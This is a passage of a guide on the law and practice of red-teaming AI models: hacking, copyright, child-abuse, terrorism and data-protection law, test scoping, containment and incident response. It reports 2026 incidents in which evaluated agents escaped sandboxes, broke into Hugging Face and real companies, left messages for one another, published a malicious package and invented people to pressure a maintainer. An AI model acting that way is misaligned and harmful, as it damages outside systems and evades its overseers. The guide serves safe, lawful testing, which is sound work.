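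Longpre and colleagues also suggest nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons as partners. A tester with no university affiliation could apply to one with a written plan and examples of earlier work, if the company had agreed to accept the nonprofit's decision.

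## Legal limits that a developer's permission does not remove

A developer can waive only its own claims, so a tester who has the developer's written permission can still commit a crime. Hacking laws usually don't matter for someone working on a local copy, but laws on illegal content still apply in full.

### Access to other people's computers

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors used to argue that anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose exceeded their access. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using a valid login that his department allowed him to use only for police work.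 Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes the ruling in his favour as a firm rejection of the Justice Department's reading.

The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that users exceed authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases. The database was open to Van Buren, so his motive for searching it didn't matter under the CFAA. But the Court didn't decide what counts as a gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the opinion doesn't explain how a wrongdoer must get past one, so a company could still argue that a contract term is a gate.

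A tester who jailbreaks a hosted model through her own account breaks the terms of service, but after *Van Buren* this is probably not a CFAA offence, because the company has given her access to the service and the model's answers are meant for her. Getting a hosted agent to open another customer's files could be an offence, because she has no right to access them.

A tester the company has banned is also in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The case predates *Van Buren*, but a tester who gets such a letter and then opens a new account still takes a real legal risk.

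In May 2022 the Department of Justice (2022) told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that prosecutors will decline most cases that rest only on a breach of contract.

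This policy gives AI testers only limited protection. A way to steal other users' chats is plainly a security flaw, but a tendency to give worse advice to women probably isn't. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue under the CFAA if it can show enough loss. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors either. The Department of Justice can also change it without asking Congress, and now keeps the 2022 announcement in an archive with a warning that it may be outdated.

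The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a program or data without consent from someone entitled to control that access. It has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). Two months later, he told Parliament in a written answer that the government's review of the Act was ongoing (Jarvis, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). In a committee debate the next day, the opposition proposed a clause that would force ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

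Security Boulevard's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* (2026) reports that the government then included reform of the Act in the legislative programme it announced in May 2026. According to The Record, a news site, the changes are to form part of a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which has long lobbied for reform, called this a turning point but said the test would be whether the bill contains a workable defence. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for.

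A planned bill gives testers in the UK no legal protection, so they should assume they have no defence until one is in force. Even then, a defence for people who find vulnerabilities might not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### When a local test reaches someone else's computer

A tester who prompts Gemma 4 on her own computer, with the network off, accesses only that computer. Her access can't be unauthorised, because she is the one who authorises it. The same is true if she fine-tunes the model or edits its weights. On an employer's laptop or a rented server, the owner's consent also matters, but Google's does not.

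These laws apply again once the test reaches someone else's system, for example if a tester gives the model a browser and asks it to find weaknesses in a real company's website, or lets it try passwords on a live server. Downloading gated weights with a colleague's login could also be unauthorised access to the site that hosts them. In each case, the person who controls the other computer has to consent. OpenAI's right to test its own agents in July 2026 did not authorise their entry into Hugging Face's systems.

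If a model leaves its test environment unexpectedly, the tester may not have committed an offence, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the UK Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. These requirements offer little protection to a tester who saw the agent probing outside servers and let it continue. The owner of a damaged server may also sue for negligence, which does not require proof that the tester meant harm.

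Generated malware is a separate problem in the UK, where the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to create a program intending it to be used in a hacking offence, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. A tester who asks for malicious code to see whether the model refuses, and keeps it on an isolated machine, has no such intention. Giving working code to strangers would be much harder to defend.

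### The US ban on circumventing technical protections

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving a loss. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

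One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for another for research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, such as tests for discrimination and harmful outputs. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre represented the academics at a meeting with the Copyright Office that August.

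The supporters argued that account requirements, rate limits and refusals might count as access controls under section 1201, and that fear of liability deterred researchers. They also argued that the research was fair use of any copyrighted code involved, because its purpose was to find flaws and it didn't compete with the product.

The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the request had no real limits and argued that bypassing a model's guardrails gives the user no additional access to a copyrighted work. A group representing creative industries pointed out that the Copyright Office couldn't protect anyone from a breach-of-contract claim. ACT, another opponent, wanted policymakers and regulators to settle the security and privacy questions first.

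The Register agreed with the exemption's supporters that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. She recommended against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) because she didn't think section 1201 was what stood in the researchers' way. The Librarian accepted all her recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

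Her main reason was that the methods they described probably didn't count as circumvention:

| Measure | What researchers did | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Opened a new account after a ban | A login does control access, but most district courts have held that using valid credentials doesn't circumvent it |
| Rate limit | Added delays or changed internet addresses | A limit asks users to hold back, not to supply information, and adding delays is closer to compliance |
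| Refusal training, filters and system prompts | Wrote jailbreak prompts | Almost endless other prompts get through, and the service processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |
| Refusal training | Fine-tuned the model | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the training by accident, so it is unlikely to be an effective access control |

The Register's other reason was that companies could shut researchers out regardless of the law on circumvention. The supporters cited a study whose authors limited their tests of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. She accepted that suspensions hindered the work, but found no sign that section 1201 had deterred the researchers. Longpre and Klyman had helped to write the 2024 safe harbour proposal, and she also quoted its admission that legal protection doesn't stop a company from suspending accounts.

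According to the proposal, researchers could test Meta's models locally without risking their accounts. This counted against extending the exemption to downloaded models. The supporters cited studies of open models but named none that section 1201 had hindered. The Register therefore limited her analysis to hosted services.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, disagreed and supported an exemption for trustworthiness research. It accepted most of the Register's analysis, but thought that a jailbreak could be circumvention if it made a model reveal a system prompt it was trained to withhold. This is the hardest case for the Register because the refusal protects a text that already exists and that copyright may cover, while a refusal to write malware only prevents a new text from being created. The Register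 answered that the jailbreaks in the evidence were unlikely to be circumvention, but didn't discuss this difference.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Register's reasoning because it means that common AI research techniques alone don't violate section 1201. The Register warned that granting the exemption might wrongly imply that researchers without one were breaking the law. But she was ruling on limited evidence, and courts don't have to follow her. Her reasoning helps most with testing that uses prompts and least with attacks on logins, which she said could violate section 1201.

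Section 1201 is even less of a risk for local testers. Someone who abliterates Llama 4 breaches Meta's licence but already has full access to the weights. Refusal training controls what the model writes, not access to the file. Section 1201 could matter if a developer shipped encrypted weights inside a phone app and a tester broke the encryption to study them. The developer's permission would resolve this if the developer owns the copyright, because the statute defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority.

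The next round of section 1201 exemptions is under way. In April 2026 GitHub, a site for sharing code, asked developers which section 1201 issues it should prioritise (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). The petition period closed on 24 August. On 28 October the Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review.

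New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if the evidence makes harm more likely than not, so a researcher could best support any AI exemption by documenting a study abandoned because of section 1201.

### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to create or keep, even on a machine with no network connection. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture, to see whether it will produce one, may commit a serious offence if it does. Deleting the picture afterwards doesn't undo its creation. Neither the developer nor a university ethics committee can authorise the request.

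US federal law defines child pornography to include a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and an image altered to show an identifiable child. The statute has no general exception for research. Someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence, but only to a charge of possession. The defence is meant for people who come across an image, and a tester who plans to make one would be unwise to rely on it.

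Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, sets out the constitutional limits in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual abuse images of real children, and courts have mostly treated images altered to show an identifiable child the same way. Pictures of wholly invented children have more protection, because the Supreme Court, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. Prosecutors can still bring charges if the images are obscene, and a separate federal obscenity statute applies even if the child does not exist.

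This gap is too uncertain for a tester to rely on. A tester cannot know before generating an image whether it will resemble a real child, and a jury decides afterwards whether it is obscene. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, based on an old ruling that protects obscene material in the home. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The judge let the charge of producing the images go ahead, and a tester would also be producing images.

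In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that includes realistic computer-generated images. People charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but that defence doesn't cover making an image.

Testers can learn a good deal without generating anything illegal. They can send prompts to a filter that is disconnected from the image model and count how many it blocks. They can also check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, so its developer has reason to remove one ability. This evidence is indirect and can't show how often the model would comply with a real request.

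Testers can also examine the training data. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared entries in LAION-5B, a public set of links to images, with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside parties, including child-protection organisations, confirmed 1,008 of them. Testers planning similar work should first arrange it with a child-protection organisation, because even downloading the images to check them can be an offence.

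Text models carry less legal risk in the United States because the federal definition of child sexual abuse material covers only visual material, although obscenity law can apply to writing. Stopping each answer early reduces that risk, as it does with malware. Someone who finds abuse images by accident should stop, avoid copying them and get legal advice on how to report them. A provider of rented hardware may report the images first, since US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about.

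On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced a scheme under which ministers would designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The announcement did not change the law, because the scheme depended on an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before Parliament. The scheme may not be in force. An organisation could rely on it only if the relevant provisions had taken effect, ministers had designated the organisation, and its test met the conditions. Otherwise the ordinary offences apply, so the scheme does not protect a hobbyist testing a local copy of a model.

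### Terrorism, weapons and personal data

Dangerous text can also be illegal to keep. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Detailed bomb instructions from a local model could qualify, since the Act covers electronic records. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act expressly includes academic research and journalism. An independent tester could also use this defence, and would have a stronger case if they wrote a plan before the test and stored only the output it required.

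The closest US offence, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, is narrower. It applies to someone who teaches people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or gives them such information, and who either intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A researcher who grades an answer in private and deletes it has not taught or given the information to anyone.

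Export controls can apply when technical information leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of specified technology, including some useful for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. Information that is already public is generally exempt, so a model that repeats a textbook is unlikely to cause a problem, but one that supplies unpublished production details might. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations impose similar limits on technical data about military equipment. A team that tests for weapons knowledge should therefore decide who may read the answers and where to store them before generating any.

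Models can also reproduce personal data from their training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if a tester in the EU extracts and stores someone's home address. An individual can sometimes rely on an exemption for purely personal activity, but probably not once they publish the work. Anyone else needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in finding the leak, and must keep no more data than the test requires. The developer can't consent for the person whose address it is. A safer test is to fine-tune a local copy on invented records and count how many it reproduces.

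Consent is relevant under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of its controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. It is also an offence to re-identify people in data that an organisation has stripped of identifying details, without that organisation's consent. People who test how well the details were removed have a defence if they act in the public interest, intend no harm, and notify the regulator or the organisation, within 72 hours where feasible. A developer's consent could therefore prevent either offence if the developer is the controller, but it is often unclear who the controller is for data inside downloaded weights.

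The table shows whether the developer's consent makes a difference for each kind of act.

| Act | Law | Does the developer's consent change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting or modifying a local copy on one's own offline machine | Computer-misuse law | No, because there is no unauthorised access in the first place |
| Jailbreaking a hosted model through one's own account | Computer-misuse law | Yes, if the developer runs the service; otherwise the host's consent matters |
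| Returning to a service after a ban | Computer-misuse law | Yes, if the developer runs the service and lifts the ban |
| Letting a model break into a stranger's server | Computer-misuse law | No, only consent from whoever controls the server does |
| Jailbreaking, fine-tuning or abliterating a local copy | Section 1201 | Probably not, because these acts are unlikely to be circumvention |
| Breaking the encryption on protected weights | Section 1201 | Yes, if the developer owns the copyright |
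| Generating sexual images of children | US and UK criminal law | No |
| Keeping detailed attack instructions in the UK | Terrorism Act 2000 | No, though it may help to show a genuine research purpose |
| Sharing controlled weapons information with a foreign national | US export controls | No, the tester may need a government licence |
| Extracting and storing real people's data | GDPR | No, the tester needs their own lawful basis |
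| Obtaining or re-identifying personal data in the UK | Data Protection Act 2018 offences | Yes, if the developer is the controller whose consent the Act requires |

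## Setting the scope and containing the test

A tester who runs a permissively licensed model on their own machine is bound only by the law and the limits they set themselves. Those limits are easier to keep if the tester writes them down before sending the first prompt. For a chat test, a page is usually enough. Testing an agent, meaning a model that can run commands or use a network, also requires technical barriers, because the agent may act outside the written limits.

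### Writing the scope

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, recommends in its guide *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* that testers start with the decision the test will inform. They then describe the risk, work out which of the model's abilities it depends on, and set a threshold for concern.

Suppose a charity wants to put a 30-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence, such as Muse Glimmer, into a free advice app. It asks a researcher how often the model answers plainly harmful requests, and decides beforehand that more than 5% would be too many. The researcher's scope might look like this:

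| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give harmful answers to more than 5% of plainly harmful requests? |
| Model | Muse Glimmer, with the repository, revision, checksum, chat template and sampling settings |
| Behaviours included | 400 requests in English: 80 each on fraud, harassment, self-harm, illegal drugs and malware |
| Behaviours excluded | Sexual content about children, production of weapons, real people's private data |
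| Methods | Plain requests, five answers to each; no jailbreaks, fine-tuning or edits to the weights |
| Tools and network | None; the researcher downloads everything first, then disconnects the machine |
| Readers | Two named people |
| Storage and deletion | An encrypted disk with no cloud backup; full answers deleted 90 days after the report, labels and settings kept |
| Stop conditions | Excluded material appears, the machine connects to a network, or a reader asks to stop |
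| Signatures | The researcher, the owner of the machine, and a colleague who can halt the test |

Most of the terms to settle before an AI safety test are familiar from computer security. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what a client and a security firm normally agree on before a penetration test: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the stop conditions, and how long the firm keeps the evidence. The firm must also notify the client if it finds real customer data. For an AI test, the agreement also specifies the exact model and who will read its output.

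The exclusions need as much thought as the rest of the scope, because a model can produce forbidden material in reply to a permitted question. The people reading the outputs should know beforehand whom to tell about such material and what not to copy, especially where keeping it would be an offence.

Deleting the answers makes the result harder to check. The researcher can't regenerate them exactly unless the software is deterministic, and a critic may want to see why a reader called an answer harmful. Storing the answers for a fixed period is a reasonable compromise, as long as the scope states the deletion date and somebody is responsible for the deletion. The same deadline should apply to modified weights. A copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests is more dangerous than most of the text it produced, since anyone who obtains it can produce more.

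The third signature matters because the researcher has a reason to continue the test. The colleague should be able to stop it without first persuading the researcher.

### What institutional review covers

In the United States, a university's institutional review board examines research on human subjects. These are living people whom a researcher interacts with to get information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Someone who sends prompts to a model is not studying a person, so the board will often reply that the project doesn't need its review. That reply doesn't mean anyone has judged the test safe. The board would get involved if volunteers chatted with the model, or if the researcher studied how people reacted to its output.

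Federal rules also tell these boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so the risk that strangers will use a published jailbreak is outside their job. The strain on staff who read the answers is usually outside it too, and is a matter for their employer. A biosafety committee oversees laboratory work with organisms and genetic material, and may never see a project that only produces text about them.

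The researcher should therefore ask the computer security office to check the network, the data protection officer to advise on personal data, and the export control office to say who may read technical answers about weapons. An independent tester has none of these offices but can ask someone with relevant experience to read the scope and act as the third signatory.

### Twenty-two hours of reading

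The plan calls for five answers to each prompt because a model picks its words partly at random. If the model complies with a certain request one time in five, the chance of seeing it comply at least once is 20% with one answer and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five. This produces 2,000 answers in total. At 40 seconds each, one person needs about 22 hours to read them. If both readers label every answer so that they can compare their judgements, the total is about 44 hours.

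A second model can label the answers to save work. It should also run locally, because a hosted model would put the harmful answers into a company's logs and under its terms. NIST found that models used to review transcripts did best when given concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. For this test, the instructions might include a phishing email as a harmful answer and an explanation of how to recognise one as a harmless answer. NIST expects evaluators to keep combining automated tools with human inspection.

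Suppose the judge flags 120 of the 2,000 answers. Both readers check all 120, plus a random 200 of the 1,880 that the judge passed, which takes each reader about three and a half hours for the 320 answers. They agree that 100 of the flagged answers are harmful, and they find four harmful ones among the 200. That 2% rate suggests that the judge missed about 38 of the 1,880. The estimate for the whole batch is 138 harmful answers, or 6.9%.

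If the readers had checked only the flagged answers, they would have reported 100 in 2,000, or exactly 5%, and the charity would have concluded that the model was just within its limit. The number the judge missed is uncertain, but even the low end of the range (about 15) puts the batch above 5%. The result is less certain for other requests of the same kind, because the 400 prompts are a sample and the five answers to each prompt are not independent tests.

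Automated scoring also reduces how much disturbing text the readers see. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. They had looked at far more material than this plan involves, including images and video, but repeated descriptions of suicide or abuse can upset people too. The plan could limit each reader to one session of less than an hour a day, which spreads the work over four days. This limit is a judgement, not a medical standard. Readers should also be able to skip a subject or stop without giving a reason.

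The software should mix flagged and unflagged answers in random order and hide the judge's labels. This keeps the readers from deferring to the judge and gives them refusals to read between the disturbing answers.

Stopping each answer after about 100 words reduces exposure further and leaves a fragment that is much less useful to a criminal. But some answers begin helpfully and then turn into a warning or nonsense, which the fragment won't show. To measure how often that happens, the researcher could let 50 answers on the milder subjects run to the end. If the model reasons before it replies, the word count should start with the reply.

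The whole test can stop early as well. The researcher could collect one answer to each prompt and then pause. If 80 of the first 400 answers are harmful, the rate is 20%, which is all the charity needs to know, and the other 1,600 would mainly give the readers more unpleasant text. The scope has to set this checkpoint in advance, because someone who checks the count after every ten answers and stops the first time it seems alarming will tend to report too high a rate.

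### How far to push a local copy

The charity can test with plain requests alone because its users will get the model as it is, but a developer about to publish weights has to consider people who will change them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused. OpenAI wanted to know the most a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss-120b in biology and hacking.

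The study assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking, using the reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. The biology copy practised with a web browser and specialist questions. The hacking copy practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into purpose-built targets. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

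The extra training helped a good deal in biology. The tuned model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, though mostly by small margins. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

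The extra training made hardly any difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that tuned gpt-oss was also below "High". OpenAI released the original weights but not the tuned ones, and described the training only in outline.

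This was a much harder test than counting refusals, but it doesn't establish the most the model could ever do. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, and acknowledge that better ones might have made the model more capable. Agent software has improved since August 2025, and anyone can use the newer software with the same weights. OpenAI also didn't tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those could do. Wallace and colleagues add that judging each release only against earlier ones could let the general level of danger rise gradually without any single release looking like a large increase.

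An outside tester will seldom need to go as far as OpenAI did, because removing a model's refusals shows what it knows. Training the model to be better at something dangerous may create a new capability, and few testers could contain or assess the result as well as OpenAI.

### Willingness to answer and usable answers

One of the biology tests asked openly about planning an attack, and the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The tuned version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the zero was not evidence that the released model lacked the ability to answer.

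OpenAI measured ability mostly with harmless questions that require similar skills. For one new test, biologists with PhDs wrote protocols they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online. They introduced an error into each and described what went wrong as a result, and the model had to find the cause. The released model rarely refused such questions.

A tester can assess a model without producing a dangerous document. The opening words of an answer show whether the model will help, and harmless questions with known answers give an idea of how good the help would be. These questions are an imperfect measure, because someone who can fix a laboratory protocol can't necessarily carry out an attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps.

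A complete dangerous answer would be more direct evidence, but only if an expert checked it. A tester without that expertise can't tell a working recipe from a plausible but wrong one, so they would create something hazardous and learn little from it. A team with the experts should still ask whether its decision depends on the full answer, and usually it won't.

Irregular finds question-and-answer tests useful for checking a model's refusals and its knowledge of hacking, but usually insufficient for measuring whether it can carry out an attack. To measure that, the tester has to give the model tools and a target.

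### When the model has tools

An agent acts while the test is running, and some of its actions can reach strangers before anyone has read its output. The tester's rights over the model don't extend to those strangers' computers. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* applies the same idea to tools. An agent may have permission to inspect a project's code, for example, but not to contact its maintainer.

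The safest arrangement is a closed network that contains only the agent and its target. Inspect Cyber's *Evaluation Configuration*, part of the documentation for a UK government testing toolkit, shows a simple version in which a short file lists two services, the agent and a "victim" server, each in its own container (an isolated compartment for running software). Docker, which runs these containers, gives them outgoing internet access by default, so the tester has to turn it off. The tester should then confirm that an attempt to reach an outside address from the agent's container fails.

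Before the test, the tester can download the software the agent needs. If the agent must fetch things during the test, a gateway can allow only a short list of addresses and record every request. The machine should hold no real passwords or personal files. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so the addresses can't belong to real businesses.

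The instructions to the agent should also list what it may attack and what it must leave alone, but the barriers have to hold even if the agent misreads or disregards the instructions.

### Three failures in 2026

Tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reached outsiders in 2026. Each organisation had handled internet access differently, and each arrangement failed in a different way.

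OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. However, the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages and had its own internet access, and they used flaws in it to get online. They also used the server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents then looked for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, where they expected to find some.

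Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they tried.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. One team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the evaluation, but they said there was no need to stop it. When the package server crashed in early July, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

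OpenAI has since isolated its test machines more strictly, and it now uses software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

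Anthropic also believed that its agents were offline, but in this case nobody had blocked their internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude got into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

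Anthropic found these cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past runs. Six runs had reached three organisations, the earliest in April. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased newer model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. It now plans continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers, and thinks that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. OpenAI's models had broken into a real website through a similar fault in Irregular's environment. SC Media points out that the written scope of these tests was sound, but the environment didn't match it.

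AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

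AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and which systems to avoid but, according to OpenAI, hadn't told them what they could do on the open internet. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible without going out of bounds. Nobody monitored the runs live. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest hacking tests and has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

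Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate of how often AI agents misbehave in general, because AISI had switched off the usual filters and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained campaign. Some later agents also reused accounts and files left behind by an earlier one, so the runs weren't independent.

These were some of the most capable models in the world. A 30-billion-parameter model on a workstation is unlikely to discover new flaws in a package server, but it might not need to. Claude got into the three organisations with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

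On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for tests of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they include single-use machines, a strict list of permitted addresses and a plan for shutting agents down, including when the monitoring fails. The practices are mainly for large developers and evaluators, but an individual can follow most of the technical ones. For example, a single-use machine may be a virtual machine that the tester deletes after each run.

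### The first hour after a test leaves its scope

A chat test can drift out of scope without anyone noticing. A reader who asks the model follow-up questions to improve a dangerous answer has changed the method, and so has a researcher who tries a few jailbreaks because the plain requests all failed. Showing the files to a colleague who asks to see them but isn't on the list of readers also goes outside the scope. If a change seems worthwhile, the people who signed the scope can amend it before the work continues.

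In a test of an agent, any traffic to an address outside the permitted list is enough reason to stop. Other warning signs are the agent having a password nobody gave it, a new account, messages from another run, a monitor that stops reporting, or a shared service that slows down or crashes for no clear reason. The tester can also plant a canary, such as a false password in a place the agent has no reason to visit, and set an alert for its use.

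OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Someone testing at home loses very little by stopping at once and investigating afterwards. The order of the next steps matters:

1. Cut the agent's network connection from outside its machine, and stop every other run that uses the same set-up. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.
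2. Keep the machine as it is. Wiping it would destroy the record of what happened, so the tester should take a snapshot and copy the logs to a place the agent could never reach.
3. Cancel every password, key and account of the tester's own that the agent held or created.
4. List the outside systems it contacted, using the network logs. The agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.
5. Tell the other signatories, and the cloud provider if the machine is rented.
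6. Contact the owners of the affected systems with the times, the addresses and what the agent did.

The tester shouldn't log in to a stranger's server to inspect the damage or remove the agent's files. Doing so would be another unauthorised entry and could destroy evidence the owner needs. If the agent has published something harmful on a public site, the site's operator can take it down.

The owners need to hear quickly because they may not know about the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed it. Anthropic told them three days after identifying the incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about a separate breach, and criticises the October practices for overlooking outside victims. The first message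 can be short and incomplete, and legal advice about the rest can follow.

Before restarting a stopped test, the tester should find out why it stopped and check again that the barriers, logs and shutdown controls work. The settings and network logs of every run are worth keeping for at least a year, even after the harmful answers are deleted. If someone discovers a fault in the set-up months later, those records will show which earlier runs it affected.

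## Reporting a flaw when the weights cannot be recalled

A company that learns of a jailbreak in its hosted model can fix it for every customer by changing the service. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but older copies keep the flaw, and the developer usually doesn't know who has them. This affects whom a tester should tell about a flaw and how long it is worth keeping it private.

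### What an embargo achieves

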